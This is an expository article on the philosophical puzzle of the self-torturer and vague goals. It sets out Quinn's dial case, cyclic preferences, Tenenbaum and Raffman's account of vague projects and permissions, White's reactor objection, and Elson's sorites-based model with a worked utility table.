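# Vague goals and arbitrary stopping points in a series of choices

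## Why is it hard to say when to stop?

Many goals, such as a restful night or a life mostly free of pain, are vague. A person can clearly succeed or clearly fail at them, but no exact point separates success from failure. Vague goals cause trouble when someone pursues them through a long series of small choices. Each choice offers a little more of something else the person wants and does harm to the goal that seems too small to matter, but the harm adds up. Sensible people stop somewhere in the series, but philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain where to stop and why it makes sense to stop there when one more step would do no noticeable harm.

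Luke Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* (2016), describes someone who wants a restful night but also wants to stay up as late as a restful night allows. At eleven o'clock she is reading in bed. Losing one minute of sleep cannot turn a restful night into a bad one, so she reads for another minute. At 11:01 the same thought is just as convincing. She can foresee at eleven that if she keeps thinking this way she will still be reading at dawn, but that does not tell her which minute to refuse. She also cannot resolve never to give up a minute of sleep because, as Elson remarks, she would then never leave her bed.

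In *The Problem of Self-Torture*, Stephen White (2015) describes having the same difficulty with a doughnut shop on his way to the train. Today's doughnut will make practically no difference to his weight, health or bank account, no matter how many he has eaten before or will eat later.

### Quinn's self-torturer

The American philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, put the problem in the form philosophers now discuss. In the book version (1994), a person Quinn calls the self-torturer agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes electric current through her body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each adds so little current that she cannot feel the difference from the one below. She starts at 0. Each week, she may first experiment freely with different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. She then either leaves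 it there or advances it by one setting and receives $10,000. Once she has advanced, she may never go back.

Someone who accepts every offer reaches setting 1,000 after a little over nineteen years, with $10 million and a great deal of pain. She can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but she can when they are far enough apart, and near the top of the dial she would gladly give up all the money to return to 0. A reader may doubt that a thousand steps too small to feel could hurt that much. White answers that the current never stops, so the pain need not be especially intense at any one moment to ruin the rest of her life.

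The rules exclude several easy explanations. The self-torturer can freely sample the settings, so she does not choose the pain in ignorance, although Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, doubts that a short trial could teach anyone what it is like to live with such pain or so much money. She cannot return to a lower setting, so she cannot go too far and then correct herself. Weakness of will is not the explanation either, because Quinn stipulates, in a remark quoted in Portmore's *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, that she has all the willpower she needs to stop.

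The puzzle survives even if she can feel each increase slightly, as Tenenbaum and Raffman point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2012), where they raise the payment to $100,000 a step. Each increase only has to be small enough for the money to look clearly worth it.

### Preferences that run in a loop

The puzzle comes from two preferences that both seem reasonable. The self-torturer prefers the higher of any two neighbouring settings, because she feels no worse there and is $10,000 richer. She also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, as almost anyone would if the choice were between an ordinary income and a fortune with lifelong agony.

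Chrisoula Andreou, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), shows step by step how they collide. Preferences are transitive if they carry over along a chain, so that whoever prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The self-torturer prefers setting 1 to setting 0, and setting 2 to setting 1. If her preferences were transitive, she would therefore prefer 2 to 0. She also prefers 3 to 2, so she would prefer 3 to 0, and then 4 to 0, and so on up the dial until she preferred 1,000 to 0. But she does not. With "<" for "is less attractive to her than", her preferences look like this:

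0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0

Preferences like these are cyclic, and a cycle can arise with only three options. Andreou's entry gives the example of Jay, who is choosing among three jobs. Job A is very stimulating and badly paid, job B is somewhat stimulating and decently paid, and job C is dull and very well paid. Jay prefers A to B because the difference in pay is too small to make him give up the more stimulating work, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between those two is large.

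Suppose the self-torturer follows her preferences one pair at a time. In the first week she chooses 1 over 0, and in the second she chooses 2 over 1. Her preference for 0 over 1,000 doesn't affect these decisions, because she never faces that choice. By the time she is at 1,000 and cares only about that preference, the rules don't allow her to act on it. Tenenbaum and Raffman add that she would then hand back all her winnings and pay something extra to be at 0 again. If somebody sold her the way back, she would be at 0 with less money than she started with and the same reason as before to accept the first payment.

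Decision theorists call a person in this position a money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Alex owns a type C computer and has $100. He prefers B to C, A to B, and C to A, and will pay $1 each time to exchange his computer for one he prefers. After three exchanges, he has a type C computer again and $97.

The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before it, but she also prefers 0 to 1,000. Wherever she stops, there is another setting she likes better, so the existence of a better-liked setting cannot be all that is wrong with 1,000. Andreou, in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2020), calls it very misleading to describe the puzzle as one in which she ends with an option that serves her preferences worse than the one she started with. Tenenbaum and Raffman look to her attitude towards the series as a whole. If she had to choose just once from all 1,001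 settings, she would never choose the last, yet her choices between neighbouring settings lead her there.

### The orthodox theory of rational choice

On the orthodox theory, a rational agent has consistently ordered preferences and at each choice takes the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Quinn's case involves little uncertainty, so on this theory the agent should simply take whichever setting has the higher utility.

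However, no set of numbers fits her preferences. Setting 1 would need a higher number than setting 0, setting 2 a higher number than setting 1, and so on. Setting 1,000 would then have the highest number, but setting 0 would need a higher number than setting 1,000. Her preferences are therefore irrational according to the orthodox theory.

This verdict involves no contradiction within the theory, as Tenenbaum and Raffman stress, but it is hard to believe. She would accept the money for any single step, and she would give up the money to escape the agony. Neither attitude seems irrational, and it is not obvious why holding both should be. Tenenbaum and Raffman call it "obstinate" to insist that she must change her preferences simply because they break the rules, since this does not explain what is wrong with the preferences. Portmore adds that she may be unable to change them, and that the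 original question was how she should act given the preferences she has.

Budolfson sets out a better reply for orthodox theorists, who can deny that it is rational to prefer the higher setting in every neighbouring pair. Suppose that each further $10,000 is worth a little less to her than the last, while each step adds the same amount of pain. The extra money then outweighs the extra pain at the bottom of the dial but not near the top. There must be a best setting somewhere in between, and a rational person would not want to go past it. Economists reason the same way about the optimal level of pollution.

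This reply has a problem if the self-torturer begins at that best setting and receives only one offer. She would have to refuse $10,000 to avoid an increase in current that she cannot feel. Many people would say that she may take the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman build this intuition into a principle they call Non-Segmentation. Under this principle, the self-torturer must stop before the end of the series, although she may take any one of its steps if it is offered alone.

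Their companion case is an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier weeks and has no reason to expect another offer. He thinks his pain comes from an old injury. He accepts every payment and ends in agony, but he seems unlucky, whereas the original self-torturer seems foolish. Yet both face the same pain and the same money at every step. A satisfactory account has to explain why it should matter that the original self-torturer knows about the series.

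### The paradox of the heap

Some philosophers suspect that the self-torturer has fallen for an old fallacy, the sorites. Its name comes from the Greek word for a heap, and it is usually attributed to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not make a heap, then neither do two, and if two do not, then neither do three. After enough steps, we conclude that a million grains do not make a heap, which is false. The argument also runs backwards. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then a single grain is a heap.

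The argument depends on a tolerance principle, the claim that one small step never makes the difference. The reader in bed assumes that if eight hours of sleep are restful, so are seven hours and fifty-nine minutes. After 480 such steps, no sleep at all is restful too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* quotes the philosopher Dorothy Edgington on two more everyday versions, in which an unwelcome task can always wait until tomorrow and one chocolate never makes a difference to a diet.

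Most theorists of vagueness agree that tolerance principles are false, even though they sound convincing. If the first collection in a series is a heap and the last is not, the change must happen somewhere in the series. Theorists disagree about what kind of boundary this is.

On the epistemic account, there is a sharp boundary, but we cannot know where it is. Some exact minute separates restful nights from nights that are not restful. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of this account, holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but that nobody could survey all of that use or work out how it fixes the boundary. Our judgments near the boundary are also too inexact to count as knowledge. The account's main attraction is that it leaves ordinary logic unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even its supporters concede it is intuitively implausible.

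The main alternative is that there is no fact about where the boundary lies, because the meaning of "restful" isn't precise enough to settle it. Supervaluationism is an exact version of this view. It counts a claim as true if the claim holds on every way of making the word precise that respects the clear cases. One way might put the limit at seven hours of sleep, another at six hours and fifty minutes. Some minute makes the difference on each of them, so it is true that some minute does. But the minute varies, so it isn't true of any particular minute that it makes the difference.

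Elson calls cases like the restful night practical sorites because the person in them has to act. Someone looking at a pile of wheat can call it a borderline heap without deciding anything further, but at a quarter past midnight the reader must either turn off the light or leave it on. If the epistemic account is right, there is a last harmless minute, but she doesn't know which minute it is. If there is no fact about where the boundary lies, she could know everything about her own needs and still not know when to stop.

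Philosophers disagree about whether the self-torturer is in the same position. Tenenbaum and Raffman think she is not, since at every setting she is weighing pain against money, not just looking for the point at which "bearable" stops applying. Elson replies that it can be vague whether a step is worth $10,000, just as it can be vague whether some grains make a heap. Quinn had already allowed for a good deal of vagueness in the case. In a passage Portmore quotes, Quinn holds that no experiment could identify the first setting she likes less than setting 0, or even the first at which her preference becomes unclear.

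### What needs explaining

It is easy to say roughly what the self-torturer should do: turn the dial a few times, collect a good sum and stop before the pain gets bad. In the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026), Elson retells the story with payments of £10,000. Elson would accept an occasional ache in the arm for £50,000, but grants that £40,000 or £60,000 would be just as reasonable. People settle on a prominent number in much the same way when they aim for eight hours of sleep rather than seven hours and fifty-five minutes.

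White distinguishes three questions behind this advice. The first is the practical question of how the self-torturer can choose a stopping point, or at least avoid a terrible one. Picking a round number might work well enough. The second is why it is irrational to go all the way to 1,000, when she seemed to have a good reason for each step. The third is why it is ever rational to stop earlier, since moving up from any acceptable setting still earns her $10,000 with no increase in pain that she can feel.

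Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. Deciding in advance to stop at setting 300 is sound practical advice. But White imagines a self-torturer who never makes a plan, trusts herself to stop in time, and drifts to the end of the dial. She has still gone wrong, even though she broke no plan. Tenenbaum and Raffman look for her error in the nature of her goal, a comfortable life, which they class as a vague project. That may explain why she had to stop somewhere but leave it unclear why she should have refused one particular payment.

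Debate about vague goals concerns White's three questions and a fourth, whether the stopping point she chose still binds her when she reaches it. Suppose she chose 300 because it was a round number within a sensible range. At 300 she receives the usual offer. Quinn answered that a reasonable strategy which correctly anticipated all the facts "still binds", and she did anticipate this offer. But she also knows that 301 would have been as good a choice at the outset.

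## How can a vague goal require stopping without saying where?

According to the instrumental principle, a rational person who pursues an end takes the means necessary to achieve it. Someone who wants milk, for example, has to go somewhere that sells it. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that this principle is enough to explain what the self-torturer should do. Given the kind of goal she has, it requires her to stop somewhere, but not at any particular setting. She doesn't have to make a plan first or change her preferences.

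### Writing a book

Tenenbaum and Raffman's main example of a vague project is writing a book. Nobody can state exactly how good the book must be or how long the author may take, so it is vague what would count as success. That alone does not cause the trouble. Suppose someone wants to give a free hair-growth product to every bald person and to nobody else. "Bald" is vague, but she could conceivably carry out the whole project by pressing one button. A book takes a very large number of actions spread over months or years, and the author could have left out any one of them. Tenenbaum and Raffman list five things that are true of such a project:

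1. Finishing the book takes many momentary actions, such as typing a sentence.
2. Leaving out any one of these actions would not have prevented you from writing the book.
3. On many of the occasions when you work on it, you would prefer to do something else, because this bit of work is so unlikely to matter.
4. If you had done something else every time you preferred to, you would not have written the book.
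5. You would rather work on the book at every opportunity than not write it at all.

They admit that the fifth condition is stronger than they need, since a life spent writing at every possible moment might be very unpleasant. It only has to hold for a large number of occasions. Tenenbaum kept all five conditions in a later book, *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), and *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time* (Andreou 2023) quotes them from that book.

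An author in this position has the self-torturer's problem. On any given afternoon she has a good reason to put the work off, but if she does so every afternoon, she loses something she cares about far more. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe such an author reading *The New York Times* on the porch one Sunday afternoon. Around four o'clock she considers reading one more article but goes back to work. She doesn't look forward to writing, and her only reason for putting the paper down is that she has a book to finish. Years later, with the book done, she realises that she could have read the article and still finished. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that she would regret her decision, and they see nothing irrational in her lack of regret. Yet she gave up something she preferred for an hour's work that the book didn't need.

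### From one requirement to many permissions

The instrumental principle requires the author to write enough, but not to write at four o'clock on Sunday, because writing then isn't necessary for the book. Her other goals don't settle the matter either. She thinks it better to write the book and regularly visit Auntie Mary in the nursing home than to write it and neglect her. She also thinks it better to write the book and do well in the New York marathon than to write it and barely finish the race. She can hold both views and still not know whether to type, telephone her aunt or go for a run this afternoon. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that if she eventually succeeds at all three projects, and not just by luck, rationality requires nothing more of her.

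Suppose she also had to do, at every moment, whatever she then most preferred. By the fourth condition, she would never write the book, so she could not obey both this rule and the instrumental principle. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that she may sometimes work on the book when she would rather do something else, even though that particular hour of work is unnecessary. White calls the argument a kind of "transcendental deduction", meaning that it establishes the permission by showing that nobody could rationally pursue a vague project without it.

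Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, repeats the argument with a cake. Between whipping the eggs and measuring the flour, he stops to listen to the radio. One more millisecond of radio will not spoil the cake, but if he listens for long enough the eggs will turn to mush. A theory that required him to stop at one exact millisecond would be making a "gratuitous" demand, because he can bake a good cake without meeting it. But he would have no cake if he kept listening for as long as he preferred to, so a theory that required this would be self-defeating. He therefore has permissions to pass up what he most prefers, and must use some of them. Tenenbaum now calls goals like this indeterminate ends, a broader term for any end whose content leaves partly open what counts as achieving it.

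These permissions differ from the ones that some moral philosophers defend when they say that a person need not always do what is best. Tenenbaum and Raffman claim that anyone who insists on doing what would be best at each moment, taken by itself, cannot get some good things, such as a finished book. They do not claim that the author may settle for second best.

They describe the author's situation from two perspectives. The extended perspective covers the whole period in which she is writing, and her requirement to write enough belongs to it. The perspective they call "punctate" covers only the actions open to her at a single moment and what each would contribute on its own. An hour's typing on Sunday looks nearly worthless from the punctate perspective, but she must put in many such hours to write enough. She can do so only if, at some of these moments, she is permitted to type even though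 she would prefer to do something else.

### Seven shops that sell milk

Not every goal with several routes to it works this way. Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of a commuter who wants to buy milk on his way home from the office. He will pass seven shops that sell it, and any of them will do, so he does nothing wrong by walking past the first, the second or the third. But if he has passed six, he must go into the seventh or go home without milk. No shop was necessary when he set out, but the seventh became necessary once he had passed the others.

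The author has no equivalent of the seventh shop. If she keeps putting off the work, she will eventually be clearly unable to finish an acceptable book, but there is no particular moment before then when she must type to save it. Typing for one second less would always have left her with the same prospects. An entire month of work may well be necessary by the end, but she makes the many choices in that month one at a time. Tenenbaum and Raffman grant that a single action can ruin the project in exceptional cases, such as if she jumps off a bridge.

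They mark the difference with two terms. A project is *implicated* in a choice if the agent knows that one of the available actions is a means to it in the ordinary sense. The action may be necessary and sufficient for success, or it may be what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Going into the third shop is an INUS condition for getting milk. It isn't sufficient, because the commuter also has to pay, and it isn't necessary, because he could use another shop, but it is an indispensable part of one complete way of getting milk.

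A project is *generally implicated* in a choice if one of the available actions belongs to a type that meets four conditions:

1. During the period in which you pursue the project, you have several opportunities to perform an action of this type.
2. If you never performed one, the project would fail.
3. No particular action of this type is necessary or sufficient for success, or even an INUS condition of it, or at least you could not know that it is.
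4. You know that the first three conditions hold.

Typing meets all four conditions in relation to the book. Going into a shop fails the third, because a single visit can get the milk. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare acts of typing to the atoms in a car engine. The car needs its engine, and the engine consists of atoms, but the car would run just as well without any particular atom.

### Enough money and little enough pain

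Tenenbaum and Raffman attribute two vague projects to the self-torturer, leading a life relatively free of pain and making enough money. Refusing a payment is to the first project what typing is to writing the book. She will have a thousand opportunities to refuse, and if she never does, she will end up in agony. No particular refusal is necessary, since she could refuse a step later instead. In Quinn's version, no single refusal is sufficient either, since she can still turn the dial the following week. She knows all this from the start, so she may refuse a payment even though she would prefer to take it.

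If she cared only about pain, she could refuse every payment, including the first. But then she would make no money and fail in her other project. Because she needs money, she is permitted to refuse only in the later part of the series. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that she is rational if and only if she uses her permissions so that she completes both projects acceptably.

The self-torturer may not be able to achieve both her ends, money and freedom from pain, as she first conceived them. Harry, for example, wants as much money as possible and a life with no pain at all. When he learns what the dial does, he must give up or revise at least one of these ends, because it is irrational to pursue ends that one knows to be incompatible. The instrumental principle doesn't determine which end he should revise or by how much. In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) applies this to the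 self-torturer. She might settle for making a significant amount of money with only a little pain, and stop at a setting that gives her both. If she had revised her ends differently, she would have been right to stop at a different setting.

Tenenbaum and Raffman anticipate the objection that they have added projects to a puzzle Quinn stated only in terms of preferences. They reply that the preferences alone would not be puzzling, since anyone can invent a person with circular preferences. The self-torturer is puzzling because her preferences seem ordinary, and they seem ordinary because most people would not give up a relatively pain-free life for any amount of money. In their view, that refusal shows a commitment to a vague project.

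A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects* (2016), denies that people have vague projects. It argues that the vague word in a goal is usually shorthand for a desire that comes in degrees. An author wants her book to be better and to take less time, and she trades one against the other rather than aiming at some vague level of adequacy. Someone who wishes for a restful night likewise wants more rest, and cares about much besides whether the night counts as "restful". The post grants a possible exception for whimsical desires. A child on a first flight may long to be inside a cloud, and it may be vague whether the aeroplane was ever fully inside one.

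If this is right, a minute less sleep is a small loss of something the person wants, and she can weigh it against a minute's reading. Tenenbaum and Raffman's third condition would then fail at some point, because another minute of reading would no longer be worth the lost sleep. Andreou, who accepts that people have vague ends, acknowledges that this is controversial.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also give a case that does not depend on a vague threshold. Suppose that smoking does no cumulative damage, but each cigarette carries the same independent one in 100,000 chance of causing lung cancer. A single cigarette would hardly be worth worrying about, but someone who smoked twenty a day for forty years would have about a 95 per cent chance of cancer. If the pleasure of a cigarette also stays the same, the smoker faces the same gamble each time. An orthodox theorist must say that a smoker with stable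 preferences should take the gamble every time or never, unless she is exactly indifferent to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this much too strict, since a person who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits to protect her health seems entirely rational. An orthodox theorist can still insist on the strict verdict, but the case shows that the conflict between single choices and their combined result would remain even without vague goals.

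### Required to stop, but not at any setting

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the self-torturer's acceptable settings run from 200 to 400. Write "S200" for "she stops at setting 200", and "R(…)" for "she is rationally required to make it true that …". Tenenbaum and Raffman accept this:

R(S200 or S201 or … or S400)

They reject this:

R(S200) or R(S201) or … or R(S400)

In the upper line, she has a single requirement, which she can meet in 201 ways. In the lower line, there is a particular setting at which she has to stop. The upper line does not imply the lower one, just as the commuter's need to visit one of seven shops doesn't imply that there is a particular shop he has to visit.

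If she stops at 300, her choice of 300 over 301 is arbitrary, because she had no reason to favour it. She was required to stop somewhere in the range, but not at 300 in particular. Her stopping is therefore "arbitrary yet required" only in the sense that she had to stop and the point she chose was arbitrary, so nothing is both in the same respect.

This logic alone does not avoid the problem of the seventh shop. If the acceptable range ended at exactly 400, a self-torturer who arrived there would have to refuse the next payment, just as the commuter who has passed six shops has to go into the seventh. Tenenbaum and Raffman's claim that there is no setting at which she must stop depends on the range having no exact upper end. Settings shade from clearly acceptable through doubtful to clearly unacceptable. In the blog post *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum calls it extremely implausible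 that there is a last setting at which she may stop.

They hedge the claim by saying that either no exact limit exists or she can't know where it is. They add that a limit she can't locate doesn't affect whether she chose sensibly given what she knew. They need the second possibility as a fallback because Elson argues that the puzzle is only a sorites, in which some step does make the difference.

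At each setting in the acceptable range, the self-torturer may either take the payment or refuse it. But she can keep taking payments until she has clearly gone too far. She has then acted irrationally over the whole period, even though no single choice was irrational. Tenenbaum calls this possibility nonsupervenience.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that, to stop, the self-torturer needs to know only how to use one of her permissions in time. They compare her to someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second online would never make the difference, yet people go back to work with enough time left, without tossing a coin or picking a number. Presumably some psychological mechanism causes them to stop when they do, but it doesn't justify stopping at that second rather than the next. A plan might help the self-torturer stop, and she is allowed to make one, but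 on this account she doesn't need it.

### One offer or a thousand

Non-Segmentation allows the self-torturer to take any single step if it is offered alone. Tenenbaum and Raffman test this principle on Barry, who has chronic back pain. His pain is as bad as the self-torturer's would be at a setting where she should stop or should already have stopped. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection of VitA, a drug they are testing. The injection will slightly aggravate his back condition, but he won't feel the difference. Barry knows that repeated injections would eventually leave him in so much pain that he would return all the money to undo them. But the researchers are trustworthy and want to give him only one.

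It would be odd to tell Barry to refuse, but an orthodox theorist must do so if Barry's pain is already at the level of the self-torturer's best setting. The theorist can't let Barry accept on the ground that he will get no further offers, because the pain and the money in this choice are the same whether or not more offers follow.

Tenenbaum and Raffman can treat the two cases differently. The self-torturer may refuse a payment because she has to make refusals of that type from time to time. Barry gets one offer. Either he has no series of similar opportunities, or he could accept every one that arose and still lead a relatively pain-free life. His project is therefore not generally implicated and he has no special permission to refuse, so Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that he is rationally required to take the money. If researchers all over his university were running similar experiments,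 he would be permitted to refuse, which also seems right.

The amnesiac self-torturer forgets every earlier offer and expects no more. Unlike Barry, he does face a long series, but he does not know about it. The fourth condition in the definition of general implication therefore fails each week, and he has no more permission to refuse than Barry has. When he ends in agony, he has made no mistake given what he knew. The original self-torturer knows about the series, so if she ends in agony, it is because she failed to use her permissions.

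Both verdicts depend on what counts as an action of the same type. Barry has presumably spent his whole life trying to avoid serious pain, and he must often have put up with a little discomfort for some benefit. His injection belongs to a very long series if the relevant type is "accepting slight pain in return for something worthwhile", but not if it is "accepting an injection of VitA". Tenenbaum and Raffman acknowledge that a full account would have to say which types of action are the right ones, but they set that question aside as a difficult one.

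### The worker near the reactor

White accepts much of this account but thinks it proves too much. He imagines someone writing an article in an office near a nuclear power plant. The plant starts leaking radiation, and the authorities recommend leaving the area for a few weeks. Radiation levels are not very high, so she might stay and still live reasonably long, but she has reason to believe staying would shorten her life considerably. Her deadline is far off, and she can easily write at home.

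She should clearly leave. But typing is generally implicated in her project of writing the article. She knows that she has to type on some occasions, but that no particular occasion is necessary. If general implication were enough to make an option permissible, she could rationally stay at her desk.

White suggests a principle to rule this out. Suppose you are choosing between two options, and only their effects on your projects matter. You know that one option would substantially increase your likely success in a worthwhile project, and that neither taking nor forgoing the other would make any appreciable difference to any project. Under White's principle, you must choose the first option. This principle is much weaker than a rule to maximise expected utility at every moment, and it correctly requires the worker to go home.

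However, the principle also seems to require the self-torturer to take every payment. Each payment makes her noticeably richer, and each refusal spares her an amount of pain that makes no appreciable difference to her life. If she followed the principle every week, she would reach setting 1,000. White concludes that Tenenbaum and Raffman need to explain when general implication makes an option permissible, in a way that distinguishes the worker from the self-torturer.

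Tenenbaum and Raffman had already conceded that the permission has limits. They give sensible verdicts on particular cases but no general rule. Someone who must act now to save a loved one from a burning building probably may not type a few more pages instead. It may also not be rational for a patient to work on a book when it is time for a dialysis appointment. A dying author who has written only a few pages and has no hope of finishing can no longer pursue the project, so she can't cite it as a reason to spend her last hours typing. They also consider an author who works far more than the book requires and never does what she would most enjoy, although her other projects don't suffer. They are inclined to call her irrational but say they would need a further argument to show it.

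The deathbed case also raises a problem about the self-torturer who has already gone much too far. Elson points out that nobody would advise her to keep taking payments, because each one makes things worse. But her project of living a relatively pain-free life can no longer permit her to refuse, since such a life is already beyond her reach. Tenenbaum and Raffman would have to give her some further end, such as avoiding even worse agony. That would bring them closer to the view that she wants less pain rather than more.

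Tenenbaum and Raffman might answer White by questioning whether each payment makes a substantial difference to her. Her project is to make enough money, and at setting 300 she has $3 million. If that is already enough, another $10,000 does little for the project, and White's principle does not apply. But they also want to say that Barry must accept his $100,000, which suggests that a single payment can matter a good deal even to someone who isn't poor. They can reply that Barry prefers more money and has no project that permits him to refuse it. White could then restate his principle in terms of preferences, and the problem would return.

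A more promising answer is to describe the worker's type of action more narrowly. She needs to type, but she does not need to type beside a leaking reactor. If she left every time something like this happened, she would still finish her article. Under the narrower description, then, her staying fails the second condition for general implication, and she has no permission to stay. The self-torturer, by contrast, would ruin her life if she always took the payment. But this answer has to justify a narrow description for the worker while keeping a broad one for the self-torturer. If the self-torturer's action were described as "refusing a payment at setting 300", it would be something she has very few occasions to do and never needs to do, and she would have no permission to refuse either. This answer to White's objection therefore depends on the question about types of action that Tenenbaum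 and Raffman set aside.

Tenenbaum's later work offers another way to limit the permission. In his example, he is watching an important match when he notices that his child is in distress. He must attend to the child, and his explanation doesn't depend on how strong his desires are. Besides following his team and caring for his children, he has a higher-order end of putting his children's welfare first, which he calls a reflective preference. The worker near the reactor presumably ranks her health above a few hours' typing in the same way, so she must leave. The self-torturer may have no such ranking of one payment against one small increase in pain. If she did rank every payment above every small increase, she would be committed to turning the dial to the end, and she would have to revise that ranking or give up on a relatively pain-free life.

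This explains the difference between the two cases for people who have the right priorities. It works less well for a worker who has never ranked her health above her article. Tenenbaum holds that instrumental rationality does not tell people what to care about, so he cannot simply require her to adopt that ranking. Yet White's judgment that she should leave doesn't seem to depend on whether she ranks her health higher.

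## Is the stopping point arbitrary, or is there a best one we cannot find?

On Tenenbaum and Raffman's account, the self-torturer may refuse a payment even though she would prefer to take it. She needs this permission only if taking the payment is the better choice at every setting. But defenders of orthodox theory think the payments stop being worth the pain at some setting, so a person who always does what is best for her will stop in time. She may not be able to tell where that is, but they see this as a problem about vagueness or self-knowledge and no reason to change the theory of rational choice.

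### The shepherd and his cairn

Elson begins with an example from the political theorist Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that will guide him in the hills, before nightfall. Each stone takes time and effort to find, and no single stone makes the difference between a cairn and a collection of stones. So he may as well rest for a few minutes and leave out the first stone. The same reasoning applies to the next stone and the one after that, until it is too late to build anything.

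Elson removes the vagueness to see what difference it makes. Another shepherd, John, will get 200 utils (units of utility) from a cairn of at least 15 stones. He has ten hours until nightfall. Each stone takes half an hour to move, and he loses 4 utils each time because he misses an episode of his favourite television programme. He can't stop once he starts, and an unfinished cairn is worthless. John should watch television for two and a half hours and then move 15 stones, which leaves him with 200 − (15 × 4) = 140 utils. If he starts half an hour earlier, he moves a sixteenth stone he doesn't need and ends up with 136. If he starts half an hour later, he moves only 14 stones, has no cairn and loses 56.

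Following orthodox theory leads John to the right choice here, even though he considers only one half-hour at a time. Waiting gives him one more episode and one fewer stone, so it is better unless he could finish a cairn by starting now but not by starting half an hour later. That exception applies only when he has seven and a half hours left.

In Tuck's version, nobody can say how many stones a cairn needs. Elson argues that the reasoning is otherwise the same. Waiting would always be better for the shepherd only if taking one stone from a cairn always left a cairn. This is a tolerance principle, and it fails somewhere between twenty stones, which make a cairn, and five, which do not. Under orthodox theory, the shepherd should therefore start at the last moment when he can still build a cairn, rather than rest all day, although it is vague when that moment is.

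### A best setting on the dial

According to Elson, it is vague whether the self-torturer's next step is worth the money. The self-torturer isn't looking for the last bearable pain, since she should stop long before that.

He distinguishes two kinds of desire. A *binary* desire is either satisfied or not, like a wish to see the polar bears in Churchill, Manitoba. The shepherd's desire for a cairn is binary, even though "cairn" is vague. An *essentially comparative* desire is for more of something rather than less, with no threshold beyond which the person stops caring. The self-torturer's desires for more money and less pain are comparative. This difference explains why she and the shepherd should act differently once they have gone too far. The shepherd may as well spend the evening watching television, but the self-torturer should still refuse the next payment.

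Elson then models her choice with numbers. Each setting brings money worth 5 utils, and her pain grows by about a third from one setting to the next. At setting *x*, her net utility is roughly 5*x* − 1.33^*x*. With the exact growth rate he uses, the results are as follows:

| Setting | Money | Pain | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 45 | 13.1 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
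| 11 | 55 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

Moving from 9 to 10 adds 4.3 utils of pain, which is less than the payment is worth, but moving from 10 to 11 adds 5.8, which is more. She should therefore stop at 10. By 16 she is worse off than if she had never started. The numbers are invented, but other smooth curves give the same general shape if the early payments leave her better off and the late settings leave her worse off than setting 0.

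Now suppose that her preferences are vague, so that nothing about her settles whether the pain becomes 25 per cent worse with each setting, 40 per cent worse, or something in between. The best setting is 14 at 25 per cent, 8 at 40 per cent, and between 8 and 14 at the rates in between. Every exact version of her preferences has a best setting, so it is true that there is one. But no setting is best on all the versions, so it is not true of any particular setting that it is the best.

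The tolerance principle here is that if one setting is not the best, the next one isn't either. This is false of the setting just before the best one, wherever that is. A reviewer objected that the principle is less convincing than the one about heaps. Elson replies that people find it hard to believe that any particular payment is the first one not worth taking, or the self-torturer would not puzzle them. The borderline cases of "cairn" may cover a range of only about five stones, which is enough for a paradox. On a dial with a thousand settings, many more settings could be borderline.

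### Picking a point in the borderline zone

On Elson's view, the choice of where to stop is still arbitrary if there is no fact about which setting is best. If the self-torturer stops outside the borderline zone, she has definitely done worse than she could have. He thinks she should prefer to stop inside it, where it is indeterminate whether she has done the best she could. Since no setting in the zone is definitely better than any other, she should just pick one, as the donkey in the story of Buridan's ass should pick one of two equally good piles of hay.

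This is almost the same advice that Tenenbaum and Raffman give, but for different reasons. In Elson's account, there is no fact within the zone that the next payment would leave her better off, so she needs no special permission to refuse. The advice differs when somebody receives a single offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman think Barry, the man with chronic back pain, should accept his one injection. Elson's model implies that he should refuse if his pain is past the borderline zone.

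Elson acknowledges exceptions to the rule that she should prefer an indeterminate best to a definite second best. If one option is worth either 100 utils or 10, with no fact about which, and another is definitely worth 80, the second is the better choice. He doubts that such exceptions matter for the self-torturer, but they can if the zone is wide. In the example where the best setting lies between 8 and 14, stopping at 14 is worth 47 utils if the pain grows by 25 per cent and −41 if it grows by 40 per cent. Stopping at 7 is worth 30 or 24 respectively. Setting 7 is definitely not the best, since 8 is better on every version, but it looks much more sensible than 14. If the zone were narrower, say from 9 to 11, she would risk much less by picking freely within it.

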